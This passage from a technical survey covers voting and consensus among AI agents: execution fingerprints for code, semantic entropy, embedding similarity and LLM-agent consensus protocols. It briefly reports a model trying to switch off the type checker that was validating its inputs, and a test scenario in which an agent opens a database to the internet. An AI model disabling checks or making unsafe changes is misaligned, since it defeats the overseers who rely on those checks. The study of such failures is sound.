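Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the same score in *Majority Voting for Code Generation* because they consider it brittle to require whole fingerprints to match. Suppose five programs run on ten inputs, three of which are invalid. Three programs are correct, but each crashes on a different invalid input. The other two share a bug that changes their results on five valid inputs. All five programs otherwise give the same results. Grouping by fingerprint puts each correct program in a group of its own, so it returns one of the faulty pair. Under the points system, each correct program scores 24 and each faulty one 22, so a correct program wins. The drawback is that a program loses very few points for a bug on one rare input.

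### Inputs matter more than the voting rule

Jiang and colleagues tested these rules on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ (164 problems) and MBPP+ (378). They ran three Gemini models at three levels of thinking effort on both sets, which makes 18 configurations, and sampled 50 programs per problem. For each problem, a model described ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and wrote five inputs of each kind.

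Weighted voting gives a program more weight the more inputs it handles without an error. Fingerprints, MBR-Exec and weighted voting were statistically indistinguishable in every configuration tested. Fingerprints scored from 0.79 percentage points below weighted voting to 0.61 above it, and from 0.61 points below MBR-Exec to 1.22 above it.

The source of the inputs made a larger difference. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval+ problems that fingerprint voting solved with 100 candidates per problem, one thinking level for each model, and only the problems for which every source had produced inputs:

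| Source of inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model describes kinds of input, then writes them | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Model writes inputs directly | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| Random values | 94.2 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Examples in the problem statement | 95.0 | 86.6 | 90.9 |

The biggest gap was 11.3 points, with weighted voting on Flash. Most of the benefit came from having a model write the inputs, since describing the kinds of input first added at most 2.1 points. A few good inputs worked nearly as well as many. In a separate test with Flash, five inputs per problem gave 95.1%, ten gave 96.3%, and thirty and fifty both gave 97.0%.

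Their syntax-tree vote, which compares programs without running them, solved between 90.9% and 95.7% of the problems in the three configurations where they tried it. This was 1.8 to 3.1 percentage points below the best rule that used execution.

### Does the vote beat a single program?

The paper's headline comparison greatly overstates how useful execution was. The best execution-based rule beat "majority voting" by 19 to 52 points, but this majority vote also runs the programs. It scored only 39.4% to 77.4% because it discards any program that fails on even one generated input. A model that writes test inputs will sometimes write an invalid one, such as a negative number of donors, and a correct program may well stop with an error. If every candidate fails on at least one of the 50 inputs, this baseline returns nothing.

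A fairer baseline is to take the first program that Python can parse. Fingerprint voting beat it in seven of the 18 configurations, tied in four and lost in seven. The largest gain was 1.8 points, the largest loss was 1.9, and the average gain was about 0.1. The comparison is rough on HumanEval+, because the baseline reused one set of programs for all three thinking levels. On these problems, voting with 50 programs and 2,500 test runs did almost no better on average than taking the first program that parsed.

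There was little room for improvement, since the first program was already right more than 90% of the time. On average, 38 to 48 of the 50 programs behaved identically. Across all configurations, the fingerprint vote picked a wrong program 119 times when a correct one was available. In 88 of those cases, the single program the model writes at temperature zero was correct.

Voting helps much more on harder problems. Launer and colleagues sampled 64 programs per problem from a small open model on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A single program was right 30.8% of the time on average, and the program chosen by vote was right 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 programs was right on 48.9% of problems, so voting achieved more than half of the possible gain. They also discarded any program that failed on an input, but their inputs came from the benchmark and were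 valid, so a correct program should not have crashed. An agent with a new task would have to generate its own inputs and might gain less.

### Abstaining when the largest group is small

Ravuri and Amarasinghe's method returns a program only if the largest group contains at least a share $\tau$ of the candidates. They tested this on LiveCodeBench with 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, two models from 2024. A single program was right about 35% of the time. Always returning a program from the largest group solved 51% of the problems.

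Raising the threshold made errors rarer but left more problems unanswered. With a threshold that kept errors to 2% of the returned answers, the system solved 36.8% of the problems. At a threshold of 0.57, none of the returned answers was wrong, but the system answered only 15.6% of the problems.

Those 15.6% are 33 problems. Even if the threshold had been fixed beforehand, 33 correct answers in a row would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose it after seeing which answers were wrong, so the evidence is even weaker.

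They also prove a bound on how much chance can inflate the largest group's share. By this bound, a behaviour that the models produce 37% of the time has less than a one in 3,000 chance of reaching 57% among 100 programs. But the bound does not show whether a common behaviour is correct. On HumanEval, an easier set of problems, four wrong answers were above the threshold for a 2% error rate. In all four cases the model had misunderstood the task. After Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a clarifying sentence to each task, the largest group was correct.

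### Searching for inputs that separate two programs

Inputs written from the task description alone can miss a bug that is obvious in the code. A reader comparing programs A and C can see that one uses `>=` and the other `>`, and so try £50. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) introduces ProbeGen, a method that automates this. A language model reads two programs and writes inputs on which it expects them to differ. The system runs both programs on those inputs and shows the model the results. If the results match, the model tries again. ProbeGen counts the programs as different only when their results differ, whatever the model's opinion.

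To group many programs, ProbeGen starts with all of them in one group. It picks two programs from the largest group, searches for an input that separates them, runs every program on that input and splits the groups by their results. Allamanis and Yin repeated this up to ten times per problem.

Some of the differences ProbeGen finds don't matter. In one task, a function had to count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. Two solutions treated the Greek letters "ΣΣ" differently, because the lower-case sigma has a special form at the end of a word. This is irrelevant in a student exercise but could be a bug in software that Greek speakers use. A second model therefore reads the task, the input and the two results, and decides whether the difference matters.

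On a benchmark of Python problems, a typical program was right 40.6% of the time. A program from the largest group was right 44.6% of the time with the filter but only 40.6% without it, so the false splits cancelled the whole benefit of the vote. The filter was still sometimes wrong. Allamanis and Yin checked a sample of the differences it had classified as important and agreed with 77% of them.

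Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, instead use a logical solver to search for inputs on which programs differ, much as Klopfenstein and colleagues do for database queries. In one problem, the solver found that the input `[0, 0, -1]` made one program return 0 and another return 1. With ten programs per problem from each of seven models, the method raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. At least about half of this gain came from a simpler step, discarding programs that failed the examples in the problem statement. Without that step, accuracy was 4.4 points lower on HumanEval+ and 4.0 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

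When the solver finds no separating input within its time limit, the system counts the programs as equivalent. If a comparison is too hard for the solver, the system can therefore wrongly group different programs together. Specifying which inputs were valid raised the accuracy of pairwise verdicts on LiveCodeBench from 72% to 87%, but the accuracy of the selected programs only rose from 64.6% to 64.7%. Most of the additional correct verdicts evidently didn't change which group was largest or which program represented it.

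### Asking a model which results are right

A separating input also makes it easier to judge which program is correct. Finding which of two long programs has a bug by reading the code is hard, but it is often easy to see which of their results on that input fits the task. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) uses this to replace the vote with a tournament.

Their example is a function that returns the length of a string. Of four candidate programs, one is correct, one always returns 6, and the other two return one less and two less than the right length. On the input "Banana", the first two programs return 6, so they form a group, and the others return 5 and 4. A language model compares the results of two groups at a time and picks the more suitable one. The group that returned 6 wins the most comparisons. The model then judges whether the programs in the winning group are equivalent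 and, if they aren't, suggests an input that separates them. It suggests "Apple", and the system runs the programs and confirms that one returns 5 and the other 6. A final comparison picks 5, so the correct program wins.

The tournament does not use group size, so a correct program can win even if no other agent agrees with it. On HumanEval, with 25 programs per problem from each of five older models, the tournament picked a correct program about 92% of the time on average. Choosing the largest group instead lowered this by 24.6 points, to about 67%, and a single program was right about 45% of the time. These figures exclude problems where all 25 programs were right or all were wrong, since no selection method could affect those.

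The judge in these tests was OpenAI's o1-mini, which is much better at programming than the models that wrote the candidates. But the tournament also helped when o1-mini judged its own programs. On LiveCodeBench it raised the success rate from 66.7% to 95.8%, again excluding problems where selection made no difference. The tournament used an average of 26 queries per HumanEval problem. Because the model judges which results are right, this method checks correctness, though it can make mistakes. The agreement test only reduces the number of comparisons the model has to make.

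### When running the programs is difficult

Many agents write code that nobody can run on demand, because it needs a customer's database, special hardware or a library that isn't installed. Even on a benchmark of self-contained problems, ProbeGen couldn't test 11% of the programs, in some cases because they weren't ordinary functions with inputs and outputs.

One substitute is to have a language model read two programs and judge whether they are equivalent. *Functional Entropy* (2026) grouped programs this way and then ran them to check the groups. Purity, which measures how far the programs in each group behave alike, was above 93%. That figure may overstate how well the model judged equivalence, because most candidates for an easy problem behave the same anyway. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, putting all 50 programs into a single group would have given a purity between 76% and 96%.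 The check also couldn't detect when the model had wrongly separated equivalent programs, because matching results on a finite set of inputs don't prove equivalence.

Other substitutes seem to work less well than execution. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) grouped the same programs in five ways and measured how closely disagreement between programs tracked their failures on hidden tests. Grouping by execution gave the strongest relationship for all four models they compared. Similarity of code text was weaker. A logical solver, a model trained to detect whether one text implies another, and similarity scores from a neural network were generally weaker still. The solver often ran out of time on complex programs.

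Running code can also be unsafe. If the charity asks for a program that emails every donor, a vote among 50 candidates with 50 inputs each takes 2,500 runs, and each run could send real emails. A sandbox can block the emails, but then every program may stop with the same error and look equivalent. The usual solution is a stand-in for the mail server that records each message without sending it, so that the fingerprint can include who would have received what. The inputs need the same caution as the candidates, because a model writes them as code too. In one of Allamanis and Yin's searches, the model tried to switch off the type checker that was checking its inputs.

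Side effects can be less visible than an email. Two functions may both return the correct median, but one sorts a copy of the list of donations and the other sorts the original. If another part of the software relies on the original order, only the first function is safe to use. A fingerprint that contains only returned values treats the two functions as the same. Cho and colleagues avoid this error by also comparing any changes each program makes to its inputs.

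Programs that use random numbers or the current time cause false splits, because two runs of the same program can produce different fingerprints. Running each program twice will reveal many of these cases. Fixing the random seed and the clock makes a program repeatable, but two correct programs may still use the random numbers in a different order and get different results.

A task can also have several correct outputs. If they differ only in the order of a list, they can be sorted before they are compared, as in the previous section. Sorting doesn't help if the task asks for any route that visits every donor, since two correct routes may have nothing in common. Ravuri and Amarasinghe treat such tasks as out of scope. Only seven of their 219 LiveCodeBench problems were of this kind, but including them lowered the share of problems solved at the 2% error threshold from 36.8% to 31.1%. For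 the route task, a script can check whether each output is correct by confirming that it visits every donor, so no vote is needed.

Programs with identical results can also differ in speed. On about half of the problems where Ravuri and Amarasinghe's largest group failed, its program used a valid method but took too long on the benchmark's tests. The small inputs that a model tends to write will not reveal this, so the system has to include some large ones and record the running time. It shouldn't put exact times in the fingerprint, though, because they vary from run to run and would put every program in its own group.

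## How can free text be compared by meaning?

Nobody can run a paragraph of advice to see what it does, so a vote on free text has to compare what the answers mean. Suppose a clinic asks four agents how an adult should take paracetamol for pain, and they reply:

- A: "Take 500 mg every six hours."
- B: "One 500 mg tablet four times a day, evenly spaced."
- C: "Take 5000 mg every six hours."
- D: "Take 500 mg every six hours unless you have liver disease."

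A and B give the same instructions in different words. C differs from A by a single digit, but it prescribes a dose ten times as large, which could kill the patient. D adds an exception that matters only to some patients. Exact match puts each answer in its own group.

### Does each answer imply the other?

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counts two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. A entails D, because advice for everyone covers people without liver disease, but D doesn't entail A, so the two aren't equivalent. This test groups A with B and leaves C and D on their own.

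The procedure uses a small language model trained to label one text as entailing another, contradicting it or neither. The system puts the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital. The first answer starts a group, and the system compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, in both directions. An answer joins a group if the label is "entailment" both ways, and starts a new group if it fits none. Ten answers need at most 45 of these two-way comparisons.

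Checking only the first member of each group saves time, but it relies on the labels being transitive. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not fully transitive, because the model sometimes treats nearly equivalent answers as equivalent. The groups can therefore depend on the order of the answers, although the researchers noticed no problem in practice. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proposes a different way to form the groups. A language model judges which answers are equivalent, and those judgments link the answers. Spectral clustering then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, so one wrong judgment should affect the groups less.

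Kuhn and colleagues checked their method against hand labels for 300 answers from each of two sets of questions with short factual answers. It was right about 93% of the time on one set and 95% on the other. Accuracy fell to 61% when they checked 100 verdicts on answers sampled at a much higher temperature, many of which were nonsensical strings of words from the source text. Voting needs some variety among the samples, but too much makes the answers both worse and harder to compare.

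Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, to judge entailment instead. In a typical false split from their paper, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The method separated these answers because the full date implies the year but not the reverse, though the difference probably didn't matter for that question.

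A judge may falsely merge two answers when a tiny difference in the text changes the meaning. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes answered with the mutation KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes with KRAS G12D. A judge that overlooks the one-letter difference would count these as the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

The purpose of this grouping was to measure a model's uncertainty. If $p(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

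$$-\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

This entropy is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two lowers it to 0.33.

A system can abstain when the entropy is high. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, because all the answers then fall in one group.

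Entropy is also an awkward way to decide whether to trust a vote, because it measures how spread out the answers are, not how far ahead the winner is. Ten answers split five to five have an entropy of 0.69. If five answers agree and the other five all differ from one another, the entropy is 1.50, although the leading answer has five times as many votes as any other. A system that abstained when entropy was above 1 would accept the tied vote and abstain on the one with a clear winner.

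A small sample will also miss some of the meanings a model could produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate the total with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. In the simplest version, if $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups and $f_1$ of those groups have only one member, the estimated number of meanings is

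$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

If ten answers fall into five groups, four of them with a single member, the estimated size of the effective output space is about eight. A test that is too strict will make this space look larger than it is, because wrongly separating answers that agree tends to create groups of one.

### Asking a language model whether two answers match

A general-purpose model can also judge equivalence directly, and the prompt can specify which differences matter. If the model is asked whether two answers give the same dose at the same times, a good judge should group A, B and D together and leave C out. Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that checks entailment in one direction at a time, so requiring a yes in both directions treats the two answers symmetrically. A single question about equivalence takes half as many calls, but the verdict may change if the order of the answers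 is reversed.

McCabe and colleagues tested several methods of comparing answers by meaning against human judgement. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. A human annotator removed unsuitable questions and duplicates, which left 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each one 100 times, and a human annotator grouped the answers by meaning. On questions whose answers fell into several groups, two-way entailment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge agreed with the annotator on 84% of answer pairs. A much smaller model trained for entailment agreed on 85%.

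On questions where the annotator found only one meaning, agreement with the annotator was 80% for GPT-4o-mini and 89% for the small model. Every disagreement was a false split, since the annotator had grouped all the answers together. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, but a general-purpose judge is not necessarily more accurate than a small specialized one.

A model's judgements can match people's more often when the answers are more constrained. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) had a small Qwen model mark maths answers against reference answers, and its marks matched human labels in 95.5% of 200 cases. That figure isn't strictly comparable with those from McCabe and colleagues, because a set with many obvious pairs will produce a high score.

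Matching answers well doesn't guarantee that a vote will help. *D-Mem* tested its vote on questions about long conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The system retrieved 30 stored memories, generated three answers from them and had a model check whether at least two agreed. If no two agreed, it reread the whole conversation. This scored 51.3 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, against 51.2 for a single answer, and used more than three times as many tokens. All three answers relied on the same memories, so they could easily share a mistake if the memories left something out.

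Requiring all three answers to agree raised the score to 53.5, because the system reread the conversation more often. Rereading it every time raised the score to 55.3. Disagreement was useful here mainly as a signal to reread the conversation.

### Picking the most consistent answer

In universal self-consistency, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model reads all the answers in one prompt and picks the most consistent one, rather than comparing them in pairs. The table shows some of their results, as percentages, with eight answers per question. The ordinary vote compared final answers on the maths problems and query results on the database questions.

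| Task | Random answer | Universal self-consistency | Ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 82.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| MATH, competition maths | 28.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| BIRD, database queries | 41.9 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness of free text | 62.9 | 67.7 | not applicable |

The method nearly matched the ordinary vote without using a parser or running the queries. Changing the order of the answers had little effect on the results, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points across five orders. More answers did not always help. Accuracy on GSM8K was lower with 16 answers than with eight, and summaries of television episodes stopped improving after five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have had trouble with long prompts and counting.

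It is also unclear how much of the improvement on summaries came from consistency. On government reports, the method raised the average score from 38.5 for a random choice to 40.2 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Asking the model to pick the most detailed summary instead raised it to 42.4. A model may be picking a summary that looks good without measuring agreement.

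Later tests found smaller gains, or none. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, used the method to choose among five answers to each question on seven benchmarks. The average score rose from 43.4 to 48.4 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It rose only from 68.4 to 69.4 for answers from GPT-4o, but these were also chosen by Llama, the weaker model. When Ontalvilla and colleagues used the method on news summaries, the chosen summary scored lower than a random one at every number of samples they tried with Llama.

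The method never forms groups, so it produces no vote count. If it returned answer A to the clinic, nobody could tell whether the model had treated the overdose in C as support for A. The clinic also couldn't set a minimum number of votes and abstain when no answer reached it.

### Comparing texts as vectors

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content point in similar directions. The usual measure of semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

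$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, two texts count as agreeing if their vectors are less than about 32 degrees apart. The method takes little compute because each answer needs only one pass through a small model, and comparing the vectors is simple arithmetic.

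Two texts can get a high similarity score because they share a topic, even if their meanings are opposite. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of similarity depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a long sentence was changed from saying that funding for grants "may be available" to saying that it "may very well be available". The two versions had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the sentence with the opposite meaning scored higher than the near-copy.

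Short phrases have the same problem. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports the similarity of pairs of medical phrases in three embedding models:

| Pair of phrases | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arm" and "Upper extremity" | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
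| "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

In all three models, the contradictory phrases about a tumour score higher than the two names for an arm, so any threshold low enough to match "arm" with "upper extremity" will also match a cancer diagnosis with a finding of no cancer.

Numbers are also hard to compare using embeddings. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) embedded random numbers between −1000 and 1000, and found that numbers that look alike often had more similar vectors than numbers of similar size. This suggests that an embedding test would probably group answers A, C and D, which are almost identical as text, and might leave out B. A system that picked an answer at random from that group would recommend the overdose one time in three.

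McCabe and colleagues also tried embeddings on their 131 questions, using a clustering method that links answers whose similarity reaches a set minimum. On questions with several meanings, the groups matched the annotator's on 82% of pairs when the minimum was 0.95, and on 66% when it was 0.85.

### Agreement in representation space

Ontalvilla and colleagues tested whether embeddings are good enough for voting despite these errors. Their method embeds every answer and starts with each one in its own group. It then repeatedly joins the two closest groups, producing a new grouping each time. It keeps the grouping with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer answers are to their own group than to the nearest other group. It returns the answer closest to the centre of the largest group.

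This avoids a fixed threshold. But the silhouette score is undefined for a single group, so it cannot show on its own that all the answers agree.

They generated 512 answers per problem with each of two small models and repeatedly drew samples from them. The table compares a single answer with the answer chosen from 256. The programming and maths figures are percentages correct, and the summaries are scored by ROUGE-1:

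| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, single | Llama 3.1 8B, chosen | Qwen3 8B, single | Qwen3 8B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | 66.0 | 70.1 | 83.5 | 88.1 |
| MATH500, full solutions | 52.8 | 63.9 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| News summaries | 29.2 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

The gains on programs and maths are substantial, but the summaries hardly changed, and with a larger Qwen model they did not improve. Ontalvilla and colleagues did not compare their method with running the programs, which is possible on HumanEval.

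Where exact match applies, it still did better than embedding with large samples. With 256 Llama solutions per maths problem, an exact-match vote on the final answers was right 71.9% of the time. Embedding only the final answers scored 69.2%, and embedding the full solutions scored 63.9%, because differences in the reasoning also affected the vectors. With only four samples, embedding the final answers did slightly better than exact match, at 60.1% against 58.2%.

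Another experiment suggests that grouping may not always matter. Ontalvilla and colleagues skipped it and picked the solution closest to the average of all the vectors. For Llama, this solution was right 63.9% of the time, the same as with grouping, while the solution furthest from the average was right only 30.0% of the time. Most of Llama's gain therefore seems to come from avoiding unusual solutions. They describe the two methods as nearly equivalent for both models, but Qwen lost most of its gain without grouping. Its solution nearest the average was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 89.9% with grouping and 84.5% for a single solution.

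### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses embeddings to vote on business tasks such as checking invoices and finding clauses in contracts. The system splits a task into small steps and has five inexpensive agents attempt each one. It groups their outputs by embedding, with a similarity threshold of 0.85. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best output from that group. Otherwise the system adds agents four at a time, up to a total of thirteen.

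The paper reports 3.4 errors per million steps, compared with 50,000 for a single inexpensive agent. According to an appendix, the error rates are calculated with the binomial formula, assuming that each agent is wrong 5% of the time and that errors are independent. But for thirteen agents, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, and 3.4 is the Six Sigma limit.

The calculation also doesn't match how the system adds agents. The formula counts every wrong majority as an error, as if all the wrong agents gave the same answer. At least three of the first five agents are wrong about 1,160 times per million. If they agree, as the formula assumes, they have at least 60% of the votes, so the system accepts their answer without asking more agents. Parts of the paper suggest that a three-to-two split does bring in more agents. Even if it does, four or five of the first five agents would be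 wrong about 30 times per million, nearly nine times the limit.

Patel and colleagues do report some observations. The correlation between agents' errors was about 0.4 for samples from the same model and 0.08 for models from different families. Their own formula for correlated errors bounds the error rate by

$$(1-\rho)\,P+\rho\,p$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $p$ is one agent's error rate and $P$ is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent. With $\rho=0.08$ and $p=0.05$, the second term alone is 4,000 errors per million, so the bound can't fall below that however many agents vote. For five agents it is about 5,100, which would still be a large improvement on 50,000. The paper claims that eleven agents could meet the Six Sigma limit with a correlation as high as 0.99, but by the binomial formula eleven agents miss it even with no correlation.

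They also report that about 11% of votes were contested, ranging from 8% for financial documents to 14% for contracts. If each agent were independently right 95% of the time and the embeddings grouped all the correct answers together, two or more of the five would dissent in only 2.3% of votes. Perhaps the agents made more mistakes than the calculation assumes, some steps had more than one reasonable answer, or the embeddings put correct answers in different groups. False merges would not show up in the 11% figure, because they make agents appear to agree.

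The formula leaves out grouping errors, which could be serious for invoices. Patel and colleagues say that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" have similar embeddings, so they fall into one group. But if embeddings mostly reflect how numbers look, "$5,000,000" may be closer to "$6,000,000" than to "$5M". Patel and colleagues also use a threshold of 0.85. McCabe and colleagues found that this setting matched human judgement worst among the distances they tried, although they used a different embedding model and clustering method.

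### Which differences matter?

No method can group the paracetamol answers correctly without information about who will use them. For a nurse advising one patient with a healthy liver, A, B and D agree. For a leaflet that goes to every patient, D differs from A and B and is better, but it loses the vote two to one.

Whether the BSkyB answers agree also depends on how they will be used. "1998" and "1 October 1998" are equally good in a pub quiz, but in a dispute over whether a contract had expired, the day could decide the case. A prompt for a model judge should describe the use. For example, "Would patients who followed either answer take the same dose at the same times?" is much more precise than "Do these answers mean the same thing?"

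An embedding threshold can't take such instructions, so it can fail when the task changes. For example, a threshold could be tuned on questions about capital cities, where wrong answers name a different city. If the clinic then uses that threshold for doses, where a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single digit, the threshold will merge answers that should be separate. A threshold that works for short answers can also be too loose for long ones, because changing one word has less effect on the vector of a long text.

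The similarity scale also depends on the embedding model. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) found that in one model, explanations of unrelated medical questions had similarities of about 0.30 to 0.40. That is almost as high as the 0.41 that another model gave to "arm" and "upper extremity". Anyone choosing a threshold needs labelled pairs from their own task, embedded with the model they will use, including pairs with negations and wrong doses. The tumour example suggests that sometimes no threshold will work.

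Longer answers can agree in some places and disagree in others. Two biographies might give the same birthplace but different professions, and a single verdict on whether they match would lose that information. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate factual claims before measuring agreement.

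## How do consensus protocols treat answers that differ in wording?

In the votes described so far, one trusted script collects and counts the answers. Consensus protocols work without one. Suppose several hospitals each run an agent, and none trusts another to do the counting. The agents exchange messages until they settle on one result, and the protocol has to work even if some agents crash or lie.

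### Byzantine agreement

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem in 1982 with a story about Byzantine generals who must decide by messenger whether to attack. Some generals are traitors, and a traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. A Byzantine participant is therefore one that may behave in any way, whether or not it is malicious. Faulty hardware, for example, can also send different messages to different recipients.

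If up to $f$ participants may be Byzantine and messages can be delayed, agreement requires at least $3f+1$ participants. A value becomes final when $2f+1$ of them have signed it. With four agents, for example, one may be Byzantine, and a value needs three signatures. The agents can't wait for a fourth, because the Byzantine agent may never reply. Any two sets of three signers share at least two agents, at least one of which is honest. Honest agents sign only one value per round, so two different values can't both become final.

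This guarantees that the honest agents agree, not that they are right.

Free text causes a more basic problem, because signatures count together only if they are on an identical value. Agents usually sign a hash, a short code computed from the exact text, and changing one character of the text gives an unrelated hash. If three honest agents recommend the same dose of paracetamol in different words, each hash gets one signature and no answer becomes final. Byzantine agreement also relies on exact matches, so it too treats equivalent answers as different.

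### Voting on one fixed text

One way to avoid this problem is to have a single agent propose a text and the others vote "approve" or "reject", since these votes are easy to compare. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses this method for changes that agents want to make to cloud computing systems. Each validator, an agent that reviews the change, signs a vote containing hashes of the proposal and of the evidence for it. In one example, an agent with the necessary permissions responds to a database timeout by opening the database to the whole internet.

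In He and Yu's tests, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and a panel approved 0.3%, excluding ambiguous scenarios. The share of safe changes that the panel blocks also matters, because a panel that rejected everything would approve no unsafe changes. He and Yu also warn that validators built on the same model can fail together. If four copies of one model all approve the same bad proposal, the guarantees of a protocol designed to tolerate one faulty agent in four no longer hold.

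GenLayer is a blockchain platform whose programs can call language models. Its guide *The Equivalence Principle* describes a procedure in which a leader proposes a result and validators independently check whether it is acceptable. The guide recommends exact match for results with a canonical form, such as JSON with sorted fields. For anything else, the developer has to write a test. GenLayer's *Non-Deterministic Operations Handling* adds that acceptance is provisional and can be appealed.

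Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that when a single leader proposes an answer, the group may accept a mediocre answer even though another agent has a better one, and that several malicious leaders in a row can cause long delays. In their system, the agents instead evaluate everyone's answers in the same round.

### Letting agents revise their answers

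Agents can also discuss their answers until they match, but this can be unreliable. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. The agents could see each other's proposals and had no reason to prefer any number. In 600 runs without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% reached a valid agreement within 50 rounds, and most of the others ran out of time.

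Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Both models were small, and the larger one succeeded much more often (67.4% against 15.8%), so current frontier models would probably do better. Still, with only honest agents, a few lines of code that always picked the smallest number would have succeeded every time.

In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Aegean, a protocol in which agents revise their answers and a program decides when to stop. A leader sends out the task and collects answers, with their reasoning, from a majority of the agents. It then sends that set to all the agents, and each writes a revised answer. The program releases an answer when at least $\alpha$ agents give an equivalent one and the agreement lasts for $\beta$ rounds in a row. It can use exact match, embedding similarity or a model judge to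 decide whether answers are equivalent. By default, there are three agents, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both two.

Suppose three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and the right answer is 13. A vote would return 17. After reading the others' reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake and changes its answer to 13. Two agents now agree on 13, so the program counts this as the first round of agreement and releases 13 if two agents still support it in the next round. On GSM8K, releasing an answer after one round of agreement gave 85% accuracy. Waiting for a second round raised this to about 98%, and waiting longer didn't help.

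Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a system that waits for every agent in every round and then takes a vote. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Waiting for every agent | Aegean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 93 | 98 | 97 |
| AIME, competition maths | 46.7 | 60 | 60 |
| IMO, olympiad problems | 18 | 49.5 | 47 |

Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster because it cancels slow agents once enough of the others agree. It was 20 times faster under heavy load, when compared with a system allowed six rounds. With commercial models, it was 2.7 to 6.2 times faster.

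Aegean assumes that a faulty agent stops responding and never lies, so a majority of agents is enough, but it does not solve the Byzantine problem. Its proof also assumes that an agent that reads other agents' solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The paper's own test contradicts this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of the AIME problems. When Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, was shown those solutions, its accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, so it must still have answered at least 15% of the problems wrongly after seeing a correct solution.

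The benchmarks were also mostly maths and multiple choice, where it is usually easy to tell whether two answers are equivalent. If the equivalence test wrongly treated matching answers from different rounds as different, the count would restart even though no agent had changed its answer in substance.

### Approximate agreement

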